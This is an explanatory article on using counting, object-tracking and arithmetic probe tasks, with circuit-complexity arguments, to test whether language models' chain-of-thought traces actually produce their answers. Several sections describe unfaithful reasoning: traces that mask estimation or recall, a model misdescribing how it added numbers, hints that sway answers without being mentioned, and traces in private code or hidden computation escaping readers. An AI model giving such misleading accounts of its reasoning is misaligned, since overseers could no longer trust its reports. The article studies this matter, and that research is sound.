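# Counting, tracking and arithmetic as tests of whether language models work step by step

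## A right answer and the steps behind it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. When a user asks it to count, add or follow a series of changes, it often writes out some working and then gives an answer. The working may have produced the answer, or it may merely fit an answer the network reached some other way, by a rough estimate or from memory. The two can look identical on the page. To tell them apart, researchers often use tasks that a short program can solve, such as counting the marks in a row, tracking a ball through a series of swaps or adding two long numbers. A probe task is a task of this kind, with an answer that is easy to check, that a tester sets to learn how a model reached its answer.

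### Tokens, passes and written steps

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Most current models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token in the text so far, using the lists from the layer below for that token and the ones before it. One run from the bottom layer to the top is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model stops.

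The number of layers in a model is fixed. Information only moves upward within a pass, so it can travel at most as many steps as there are layers, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it adds no layers. This matters when each operation depends on the result of the one before. A network with 40 layers cannot do 200 such operations one after another in a single pass, though it may use a method that needs fewer.

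A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results. Suppose the top layers work out an intermediate result, 20, and the model writes "20". On the next pass that token enters at the bottom of the stack, so the early layers can use a result that only the late layers had before. In a transformer, the written text is the only path from later layers back to earlier ones. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this point. A model that writes a thousand tokens gets a thousand passes in sequence, instead of the one it would get by answering immediately. How much fits into a single pass depends on circuit depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen in order.

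The text that a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought, or trace. The network can use this text as scratch paper, and it looks like an explanation to a reader. The mechanism doesn't guarantee that it is either, since later passes through the network can produce an answer without using what earlier passes wrote.

### Thirty-seven marks

In an invented example, a prompt contains a row of 37 short vertical strokes and asks how many there are. The model writes that it is counting in tens: 10, 20, 30, and 7 left over, so 37.

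The model may have reached its answer by counting. In that case, it passes over ten strokes, writes 10, continues from there through two more groups of ten, and finds seven strokes left. This is stepwise work because the model computes a series of intermediate values and uses each one to get the next.

The model may instead have estimated. Its internal states would then encode the row's approximate length, somewhere in the high thirties, and it would produce 37 as a plausible number in that range. It would mention tens because people write up counts that way, and add "7 left over" to make the sum work.

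The model may instead have recalled the total. Suppose we tell it that each stroke stands for one pocket of a European roulette wheel. Such a wheel has 37 pockets, and a model that has learned this fact can give the number without using the strokes. It could still write the same sentence about tens.

Estimation and recall are both shortcuts that skip the intermediate values. A reader can't tell from the sentence and the right answer alone whether the model counted or took a shortcut, but changing the row can help a tester find out. Suppose the tester removes one of the 37 strokes and leaves the roulette wheel in the prompt. Counting now gives 36, recall still gives 37, and an estimate could give either number or neither.

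In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on pictures of black dots. Their framework comes from research on children, who can recognize up to about four objects at a glance and estimate larger sets, but need a learned routine (point at each thing, say the next number word) to count larger sets exactly. For pictures with 80 dots or more, the researchers examined 30 written-out attempts to count by Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. In six, the model tallied the dots row by row, and all six totals were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates. Eight of those totals were also exact, so someone checking only the final answers would have mistaken those eight estimates for counts.

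Recall is at least as common when the objects are familiar. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one with an edited number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%, and 77% of their errors on edited pictures gave the usual number for that animal or object. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the models on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the edited ones. The remembered total is also the correct count on a normal picture, so a high score there isn't evidence that the model counted the parts. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had found the same problem in earlier models, which missed a fourth stripe on a well-known three-stripe logo.

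### Faithful and plausible

The usual terms for this problem come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. A trace is faithful to the extent that the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. The sentence about counting in tens is plausible whichever of the three routes the model took to 37, but it is faithful for only one of them.

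Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights the words that supposedly drove its prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when the prediction is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights give no information about how the system works.

Jacovi and Goldberg also set rules for testing, two of which apply to probe tasks. People should not judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would already need to know how the model works. Nor should testers measure it against human-supplied correct answers, which describe what the model ought to do, not what it did. The main attraction of probe tasks is that they have an answer key. Testers can still use the key to check whether an answer or a step is correct and to predict what should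 follow if they change a step, but it cannot establish faithfulness by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will therefore fail somewhere.

Later work has extended the word "faithful" in several directions. *FACT-E* (2026) applies it to the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) applies it to the relation between internal states and visible text. In the 2025 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues required a faithful explanation to be procedurally correct as well as true to the model. In the 2026 version, they say that correctness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but they still list it among four criteria that they call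 jointly necessary. The later position on correctness is better, because a trace that accurately reports a model's mistake is faithful.

### Five questions

It helps to drop the single word for a moment and ask five things separately.

1. Is the answer right?
2. Are the written steps right?
3. Does the answer depend on the written steps?
4. Do the written steps match the computation inside the network?
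5. Do the written steps leave out something that influenced the answer?

A program that counts the strokes can check the answer. One right answer reveals little about how the model reached it, but a large set of wrong ones can reveal a good deal. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had 205 models count rows of identical items and found that many wrong answers were round numbers, whatever the true total was. That pattern fits guessing rather than a tally that slips by one or two.

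A program can also check the steps by recomputing each line, but this check can disagree with the check on the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which the model gives the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 a few lines later without comment and gets the perimeter right. Correct steps don't prove that a model worked step by step, either. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the formal point that comparing a model's chain with the correct chain cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact.

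To test whether an answer depends on the steps, the tester cuts the trace short, deletes a step or plants an error, then lets the model continue and checks whether the answer changes. A change is evidence that the model relied on the steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and noted that a trace can come before the answer without causing it. Having the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on a set of easy school science questions. Such figures treat the trace as a whole, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) observes that they do not show how much the answer depends on each step. An edited trace is also text that the model might never have written, so the answer sometimes changes because the edit confused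 the model, not because the model relied on the original steps.

A step can be load-bearing, in that the answer depends on it, without being faithful. In the earlier example of the estimated 37, the network could have had its rough figure early, written "7 left over" to match it, and then added 30 and 7 to get the final answer. Changing the 7 to a 6 would then change the answer to 36, even though the network never counted seven strokes.

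Finding out how a model computed an answer therefore requires evidence from its internal states. One tool is an activation readout, a small classifier trained to recover a value, such as the running count, from those states. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) used readouts on five small open models and recovered the correct count almost perfectly while the models were outputting a wrong one. A block near the top of the network was overwriting the correct count. Since a model may not use a value that a readout can recover, researchers also have to alter the internal states to test whether the value affects the output. Barez and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's interpretability work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60".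 When a user asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but not a full account of what the model did.

To find omissions, the tester varies a suspected influence and checks whether the trace mentions it. If deleting the roulette wheel from the prompt changes the answer, the wheel influenced the answer and the sentence about tens left it out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer while the trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The method's weakness is that it only finds influences that somebody thought to vary.

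### Why testers choose counting, tracking and arithmetic

Most of what people ask a model can be checked only for a right answer, if at all. A legal opinion or a diagnosis has no agreed list of intermediate values, but a few lines of code can produce one for counting, tracking and arithmetic: the running total after each item, the position of the ball after each swap, the digit and the carry in each column of a sum. The same code can generate unlimited new problems of any length, so a model cannot have memorised them, and scoring is exact. Dai and Fan chose rows of identical items partly because such rows have no meaning and require no knowledge, which rules out two other explanations for a failure.

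The intermediate values also make experiments on dependence much more precise. With an essay question, the tester could only say that the answer had changed, but with arithmetic the tester can predict the new answer. In 4,786 + 2,959, the units add to 15, so the model should write 5 and carry 1, and the total is 7,745. If the tester then changes that carry to 0 in the trace and lets the model continue, the model will get 7,735 if it follows the altered step and does everything else correctly, or 7,745 if it ignores the change. Any other number means that the edit disrupted the rest of the calculation or that the model made a mistake elsewhere.

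Throughout this subject, tasks that are easy to check are often easy enough for a model to do without written steps, so any steps it does write may play no part in producing the answer. Even a long task may not require written steps, since a single layer can count in the idealised circuits that theorists use to model transformers, as He and colleagues note.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took solutions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, had got right. They altered one step, cut everything after it and had the model continue. On grade-school word problems, the model reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. It mostly continued with the correct numbers, as though the altered step were not there. On harder multistep arithmetic problems, the same kind of change to a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. A program can check the answers in both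 sets, but the sets differ in how hard they are for this model.

One safeguard is to measure the no-step baseline, a model's accuracy when it must answer at once. On the easy science questions in Lanham and colleagues' study, accuracy was 96% both with and without a trace, which fits the finding that the trace hardly mattered. But the baseline is only a rough guide. On the logic questions in LogiQA, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one point, from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on the trace more than on any other set except AQuA. The baseline also varies. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended less on the trace when the addition problems were easier and, on most tasks, when the model was larger and more capable, so a task that requires one model to write its steps may not require the next one to.

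## Choosing a task whose answer needs the steps

Better models may keep learning to solve tasks without written steps, so a tester would want a task that no model could solve without them, however it was trained. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, comes close to providing such a task. The argument starts by treating a forward pass as a circuit.

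### What one pass can do

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is its number of gates. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain that must work in sequence. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These circuits use NOT gates, along with AND, OR and majority gates that can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

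William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that constant-depth circuits of majority gates can compute whatever a transformer computes in one forward pass, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. In outline, each layer takes weighted averages over earlier positions and applies fixed arithmetic to the results. Averaging is mostly adding, which majority gates can do in a few levels. Stacking 40 layers multiplies that depth by 40, but the depth still doesn't grow with the input's length.

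Majority gates make these circuits good at counting. Suppose a row has 60 places, and each supplies a 1 if it holds a stroke or a 0 if it is blank. Connect all 60 to a majority gate, along with twelve extra inputs fixed at 0. The gate has 72 inputs, so it outputs 1 exactly when at least 37 places hold a stroke. A second gate with fourteen fixed zeros outputs 1 when at least 38 do. If the first gate outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, there are 37 strokes. With a gate for every possible total, the circuit finds the count all at once, without passing through 10 or 20. Real models fall well short of this circuit, as the round-number errors that Dai and Fan collected suggest, but because such a circuit exists, a correct count alone doesn't prove that a model enumerated the strokes.

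Addition is in TC0, although it looks more sequential because people pass carries from right to left. In 2,358 + 1,647, a carry starts in the units, where 8 + 7 makes 15, and passes through the tens and hundreds into the thousands. A circuit can work out all the carries at the same time. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to exactly 9, and the circuit can test this for every column at once. Multiplication is also in TC0, because a circuit can form all the products of single digits together and majority gates can add them up in constant depth.

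Even a chain of operations may not need to be computed step by step. "Start with 3, double it, add 5, multiply by 4" expands to 3 × 2 × 4 + 5 × 4, which is 44. Circuits in TC0 can compute long products and long sums, so they can compute such a chain at any length.

### When the order matters

Counting is enough when the order of events doesn't matter, but order does matter when cups swap places. If the cups start as A B C, swapping the left pair and then the right pair gives B C A, while swapping the right pair first gives C A B.

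That alone doesn't make a task sequential, though. Suppose someone walks around a circle of three chairs, following a list of instructions that each say either "step to the next chair" or "turn around". A step after an odd number of turns goes backward. A circuit can count the turns before every step at once, mark each step +1 or −1, and add up the marks to find the final chair. This takes two rounds of counting, whether the list has ten instructions or a thousand. Tracking the order of three cups is the same problem, because the walker's chair and direction have six combinations, which change in the same way as the six orders of the cups. Tracking four cups takes three rounds of counting.

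In mathematics, a group is a set of moves that can be combined and undone. A group is solvable if it breaks down into finitely many layers within which the order of moves doesn't matter. The rearrangements of three or four objects form solvable groups, so tracking any number of swaps of four objects is in TC0.

The 120 rearrangements of five objects form a group that is not solvable, and David Barrington used this in 1989 to show that sequences of rearrangements can evaluate logical formulas. The basic sequence carries out one rearrangement, then a second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. One switch controls whether the first rearrangement and its undoing happen, and another switch controls the second in the same way. If either switch is off, everything cancels and the objects end up where they began. If both are on, and the order of the two rearrangements matters, the objects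 end up in a different arrangement, so the sequence has computed the AND of the two switches. With five objects, the two rearrangements can be chosen so that their combined result is a rearrangement of the same type, which can then be used in a longer sequence, and so on to any depth. With four objects, three levels of this nesting always return the objects to where they began.

By this construction, tracking five objects can encode any computation in NC1, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. NC1 contains TC0. If TC0's fixed-depth circuits could track five objects through sequences of every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ. Evaluating arithmetic expressions whose brackets nest more deeply as they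 get longer is equally difficult, because such expressions can encode any logical formula, with 1 − x acting as NOT and x × y as AND.

Nobody seems to have proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, though AI systems settled many old questions in related areas in the autumn of 2026. As of October 7, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, and none of the titles concerns this separation. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of algebraic computation. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

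The claim that tracking five objects is a serial task rests on a conjecture, unless the network's numbers have a fixed precision however long the input gets. In that case, a forward pass falls into AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot do even the simpler task of computing whether a count is odd or even.

### The ceiling of a task

A tester cares more about how often a circuit can be right than about whether it is right on every input. So He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the highest probability with which any circuit of depth at most d and size at most n^s gives the correct answer on a randomly drawn input of length n, where d and s are constants. They then grade tasks by how the ceiling changes as n grows.

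A task is inherently serial if no fixed-depth circuit gets it right on every input. This is a weak condition, because such a circuit might still fail on only one input in a million. On an average-case serial task, every fixed-depth circuit fails on at least some constant fraction of sufficiently long inputs, so a tester can measure the difference that written steps make. On a maximally serial task, no fixed-depth circuit can beat guessing by more than an amount that shrinks faster than any inverse power of the input length.

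Their main example of a maximally serial task is the word problem of A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a list of these rearrangements, and the answer is the single rearrangement equivalent to applying them in order.

In a small example, five cups stand in the order A B C D E. Move L shifts each of the first three cups one place to the right, with the third going around to the front, and move R does the same to the last three. The sequence L, R, L produces C A B D E, then C A E B D, then E C A B D. The sequence L, L, R contains the same moves but ends at B C E A D, so counting how often each move occurs doesn't determine the final order. A trace listing the order of the cups after every move solves the problem exactly, and a blind guess is right one time in 60.

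If the task uses all 120 rearrangements of five items, a circuit could count the odd moves to work out whether the result is odd or even, which raises its chance of guessing the result from 1/120 to 1/60. That problem is therefore average-case serial but not maximally serial. Counting odd moves gives no advantage in A5, because A5 contains only the 60 even rearrangements.

Random sequences in A5 are about as hard as the hardest ones, because you can disguise a hard sequence as a random one. To do this, you insert a random rearrangement after each move and its reverse before the next, then merge each move with its new neighbors. Each merged move looks random, and the total changes only by one final rearrangement, which is easy to undo. A circuit that did well on random sequences could therefore solve any sequence by working on many disguised copies and taking the most common result. Eric Miles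 and Emanuele Viola (2013) proved the stronger result that He and colleagues use, which lowers the ceiling to 1/60. This result must also depend on TC0 and NC1 being different, because if they were equal, a circuit of fixed depth could solve every sequence and the ceiling would be 1.

### What follows for the written steps

He and colleagues prove three theorems about transformers with written traces, all based on the same observation. A procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times amounts to a fixed number of stacked shallow circuits, which is still a shallow circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

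The Necessity theorem covers the case where a trace is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a restatement of the question. One shallow computation produces the replacement and one forward pass produces the answer, so the whole procedure has two shallow stages and accuracy falls to the ceiling or below it. On a maximally serial task, accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Training cannot prevent this, because the argument doesn't depend on how the model got its weights.

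For the Depth theorem, suppose a shallow computation imitates the model's traces, and let η be the distance between the imitations and the real traces (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of traces). Swapping in the imitations changes the model's accuracy by at most η. The whole procedure is then shallow, so its accuracy is at most the ceiling. The model's real accuracy can therefore exceed the ceiling by at most η. A model that is always right on long A5 problems exceeds it by 59/60, so any shallow imitation of its traces is at a distance of at least 59/60, where the maximum possible is 1. This also means that nobody can train a model to compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens.

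Locality concerns the point where the trace ends. The model then needs only one more pass to answer, so some shallow circuit that reads the question and the finished trace can answer at least as well. Any serial work the answer required is therefore already in the trace.

Together, these results give the strongest available reason to think that a model needs its written steps to reach the answer. They don't show that the steps are faithful to the model's reasoning, or even that they are readable. A trace in a private code would satisfy all three theorems if each piece built on earlier pieces in the right way.

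### The A5 experiments

He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 moves. Models that learned to write the running result after each move solved every A5 problem at every length. When the researchers replaced this trace with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing gives (1.7%). Models that also went through reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the final answer, scored between 71% and 80% with their traces and below 2% without them.

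Other models learned to answer immediately. The researchers gave these models the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback can't explain their failures. Accuracy collapsed at 16 moves for two-layer models and at 64 for four-layer models, while eight-layer models still got 88.6% at 64. A two-layer model could follow about the first 8 moves of a sequence, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110.

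One comparison task is like turning a dial with 60 positions. Only the total matters, so a model can in principle find the answer in a single pass. Models trained to answer at once were still always right after 128 turns, but models trained to write traces did no better than chance when the researchers erased those traces. Erasing a trace can therefore show that a particular model relies on it, but not that the task requires one.

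Low scores without a trace are also ambiguous, because training may not find a shallow method even when one exists. On another solvable group with 60 elements, a shallow method can solve the whole task, so the ceiling is again 1. Yet the models that answered at once got only a quarter of the long problems right, because they had learned the part of the answer that comes from counting and guessed the rest. A similar training failure probably explains why models failed on A5 when their traces recorded only some of the running results, so that each written step had to cover two or more moves. Under the theorems, a trace half as long as the input can still be enough, because its length grows with the input.

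The results for larger models are harder to interpret. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a verbal version of the A5 problem. An object has 60 named orientations, the prompt lists how each rotation changes each orientation, and the model must name the final one. Without a usable trace, no model scored above 3% at any length from 4 to 16 rotations. But scores were just as low on the two solvable groups, and all of these networks should have enough layers to handle four rotations. The long, unfamiliar lookup tables may have been the main obstacle. Even with its full trace, Qwen3-32B got only 62% right at four rotations and 29% at eight.

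Erasing the reasoning trace and requiring an immediate answer lowered four open reasoning models' accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by between 0.52 and 0.82 (on a scale from 0 to 1). On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the drops were 0.52 to 0.60. The models still scored between 0.13 and 0.33 there, and the largest model scored highest. The largest drop was Qwen3-32B's on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high school students. These figures measure how much the models relied on their traces. Nobody knows the highest accuracy possible on these benchmarks without written steps, so the results don't rule out that a different model could solve the same problems immediately.

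### Real networks and real lengths

The theorems apply to sufficiently long inputs, but they don't give the length at which the ceiling takes hold for a network with, say, 60 layers, and that length could be enormous. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studied tasks in which a system with a finite number of states changes state according to fixed rules, which includes tracking any fixed number of cups. A network can combine neighboring moves into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Each round halves the number of items left, so seven rounds cover 128 moves and twenty cover about a million. The paper proved that every such task has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It also showed that ordinary training can find shortcuts, though the learned ones were brittle.

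A large model has dozens of layers, enough in principle to track five cups in a single pass through any sequence a tester is likely to write. If it fails, the more likely reason is that its training didn't produce the right circuit, and the next model's training might.

The theorems also assume that information can return from the top of the network to the bottom only through written text. Some experimental models feed a list of internal numbers back in place of a token, or run the same layers repeatedly before they write anything. A fixed number of such rounds doesn't affect the argument. But if the number of rounds grows with the input, the model can use them to carry out steps it would otherwise have to write down, and the visible text may show none of those steps.

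### Measuring the no-step baseline

For these reasons, a tester can't choose a task on theoretical grounds alone. The tester should measure the model's no-step baseline at every length and use only the lengths at which it is close to guessing. This rule would apply even if TC0 and NC1 were proved equal, because it depends on the model's measured performance rather than on what a circuit could compute. Many current models reason before they answer unless the user turns this off, so the tester has to check that the baseline excludes such reasoning.

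If a prompt describes swaps among five cups and asks where one ball is, a guess is right one time in five, so a correct answer is weak evidence of tracking. Asking for the order of all five cups is better. The guessing rate is then 1/60, because the number of swaps determines whether the final order is an odd or even permutation, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders. Even at that rate, guessing on 200 problems gives about 3.3 right answers on average, and six would not be surprising.

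Two further measurements help a tester interpret the results. The first is accuracy without written steps on problems with a single move. A model that fails these is having trouble with the wording or the answer format, so its low scores on longer problems are weak evidence that those problems need steps. The second is accuracy with written steps, which needs to be high. Qwen3-32B scored 29% at eight rotations, so most of the traces a tester could study would be wrong. The useful problems are too long for the model to answer without written steps but short enough for it to solve reliably with them.

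That range differs between models and can disappear when a newer one is released. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that, without written reasoning, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right but almost none of a set of problems with five to seven nested operations. For that model and stronger ones, at least, a correct product is therefore no longer a sign that the model used its written steps, though multiplication can still show whether those steps are correct. A tester can often make the task useful again by lengthening it, but then has to measure the baseline again.

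The table below applies this to the tasks discussed so far. "Fixed depth" means a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the input, and the two entries marked "probably not" depend on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

| Task | Can fixed depth solve it? | Ways to answer without the steps | How to set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting identical items | Yes | Estimating, or comparing the row with every possible total at once | Vary the total by one or two; don't treat an exact count as proof of enumeration |
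| Adding two long numbers | Yes | Working out all the carries together | Include long runs of columns that add up to 9, so that a glance at the neighboring column isn't enough |
| Multiplying two numbers | Yes | Recalling small products, or a learned parallel method | Add digits until the no-step baseline is near zero |
| Evaluating nested expressions | Probably not, if the nesting deepens with length | Working on separate brackets in parallel | Deepen the nesting, and draw the numbers so that few answers are common |
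| Tracking three or four objects | Yes | A few rounds of counting | Ask for the whole order, and rely only on the measured baseline |
| Tracking five or more objects | Probably not | Merging moves in pairs, or using the odd or even number of swaps to narrow the guess | Ask for the whole order after random moves that mix all the objects |

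## Counting: telling an exact count from an estimate

A program generates rows of increasing length, the model states how many items each row contains, and the program marks each answer as exactly right or wrong. A long series of answers can show whether the model has an exact number or only a rough one, how long a row it can handle, and what it does with longer ones. A single right answer can't show that the model went through the items one by one.

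Dai and Fan gave 205 models prompts that each contained a row such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of a's as a single integer. The rows started at one item and grew by one at a time, up to a maximum of 3,000. Each run stopped once the answers had clearly gone from mostly right to mostly wrong. The models had no tools, so they couldn't use a program to count.

### Scoring the answers

A tester should accept only the exact count, because any tolerance gives credit for estimates. If answers within 5% pass, so does a guess of 193 for a row of 200. The first version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026) passed a model at a given length if its average error over 16 rows stayed below 5% of that length. The revised version gives no credit for a near miss. Under that rule, a model that can only narrow the total down to 20 equally likely values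 is right one time in 20.

Some totals are easier to guess than others. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was much more accurate at counting the words or characters in a list when the right answer was a common number, such as 100, than when it was a rarer one, such as 83. Correctly answering 100 is therefore weaker evidence of counting than correctly answering 83, and a test full of round totals would overstate how well a model that guesses can count.

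Even a perfect score needs a large sample to show that the error rate is low. A model that gets 50 rows out of 50 right could still have an error rate of about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with a 5.8% error rate has a (1 − 0.058)^50, or about 5%, chance of getting all 50 right. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 rows without a mistake. The rows should also differ from one another, since fifty repeats of one row mostly show how the model handles that row.

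Scans need to be repeated even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next token. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts this setting, but its limit still ranged from 370 to 424 items across five scans.

### Locating the limit

A model's first wrong answer is a poor marker of its counting limit, because it is usually an isolated slip. Dai and Fan made 296 measurements, testing many of the models both with and without reasoning, and in 284 of them the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first mistake. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it returns the exact count more often than not, and find it by fitting two success rates to the model's whole record of answers.

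The program cuts the record at some length and calculates p₁, the share of right answers up to the cut, and p₂, the share beyond it. It considers only cuts for which p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below. If c₁ of the k answers up to the cut are right, and c₂ of the m answers beyond it, the log-likelihood of the record is

c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (m − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

The capacity is the cut with the highest log-likelihood. Suppose a model answers once at each length from 1 to 60, and gets 38 of the first 40 right but only 2 of the last 20. A cut at 40 gives a log-likelihood of −14.4. A single success rate of 40 in 60 throughout gives −38.2, so two rates fit better by 23.8. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement must exceed ln 60 (about 4.1) before we conclude that a limit exists. Here it is far larger, so the capacity is 40 if no other cut fits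 better.

Without the condition about one half, the program could separate a stretch of perfect answers from one that was 95% right and report that small drop in accuracy as the point where counting ends.

Among models with a measurable limit, the median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The median rose from 35 for the four models from 2023 to 56 for models released in 2026, while the amount of text that the typical model could take in grew about 80-fold. Newer models did not always count further than the ones they replaced. Capacity fell from about 620 items in Claude Opus 4.6 to about 157 in Claude Opus 4.7, and from 174 with reasoning and 208 without in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to around 100 in GPT-5.5.

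Accuracy falls abruptly near a model's capacity. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, was right at least 80% of the time up to 313 items in repeated scans, but at most 20% of the time by 345. Across the rescanned models, the median drop from 80% to 20% spanned one tenth of the model's capacity. Most repeated scans gave nearly the same capacity, but a single scan occasionally differed from the others by 20 to 30%, so a small gap between two models means little.

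This pattern is hard to explain as estimation. An estimator whose typical error is 5% of the total would give the exact number about 38% of the time for 20 items, 8% for 100 and 3% for 300. A model that is almost always right at 300 items and almost always wrong at 350 must have had an exact count and then lost it. We can't tell from the scores alone how it got that count.

### The same count in different symbols

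A routine that adds one for each item should work equally well on any symbol. Claude Sonnet 5 counted a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. The same change barely affected Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose limit fell from 351 to 349.

To see how general this was, Dai and Fan tested 16 models on eleven combinations of symbol and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between the combinations for 6%. The rest came from noise and from effects of particular symbols on particular models. The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within a model, so the section sign did not hurt performance by making the prompt longer.

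The ranking of models therefore changes less than any one model's score does when the symbol changes. "Claude Sonnet 5 can count to 89" is true of a's and commas, and a tester who wants to make a broader claim has to vary both. Testers can also vary what the items mean. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this by keeping the prompt and the make-up of the list constant and changing only the kind of thing the model has to count.

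### Reading the errors

Different ways of counting produce different errors. Suppose a model counts items one by one but has a 1% chance of skipping each. On rows of 100 items, its answers will average 99, with a standard deviation of about 1. On rows of 400, they will average 396, with a standard deviation of about 2. The errors are small undercounts, and their spread grows with the square root of the total.

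When people estimate a number of objects without counting, the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the number. Their answers might vary by 3 for 20 objects, 6 for 40 and 12 for 80, which is 15% each time. Psychologists call this scalar variability and also find it in many animals.

Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, used a standard check for it. The tester collects many answers for each true number n, calculates their mean μ(n) and their spread SE(n), and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

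log SE(n) = α + β log μ(n).

A slope β of 1 means the spread grows in proportion to the number. The model that skips items at random would have a slope of 0.5, and a model whose errors had the same spread at every length would have a slope of 0. If no line fits, the answers follow none of these patterns.

Guesses produce the round-number errors described earlier. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) reports that a model asked to add up a string of ones tended to answer 100 once the string had about a hundred ones or more. On a plot of answers against true totals, guesses like these form horizontal lines, while counts that skip items stay close to the diagonal.

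Dai and Fan found both patterns beyond the models' limits, along with an odder one in which answers were wrong by almost exactly 100. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash got the whole number right in 9 of 56 answers, but it got the last digit right in 49. In 32 of the 47 wrong answers, it was exactly 100 short. An estimate would end in the right digit only by chance. The model seems to have kept an accurate count within each hundred and lost track of how many hundreds there were.

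To check whether the model dropped the hundreds while writing out a three-digit number, the researchers asked for the answer in English words and then as separate digits. The hundreds were still missing. But Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, using a median of 1,800 tokens per row, so the error may have occurred in that reasoning.

### Where models depart from people

Testolin and colleagues showed models pictures of one to ten objects. The two older models, ViLT and BLIP-2, were right less than a third of the time. They made mistakes even with one or two objects and overused certain answers, such as 4 and 6. GPT-4V and the first Gemini were right about 74% and 71% of the time and were reliable up to about six objects. Children who can reliably handle four objects go on to grasp counting in general, so they don't pass through a stage where they are reliable only up to six.

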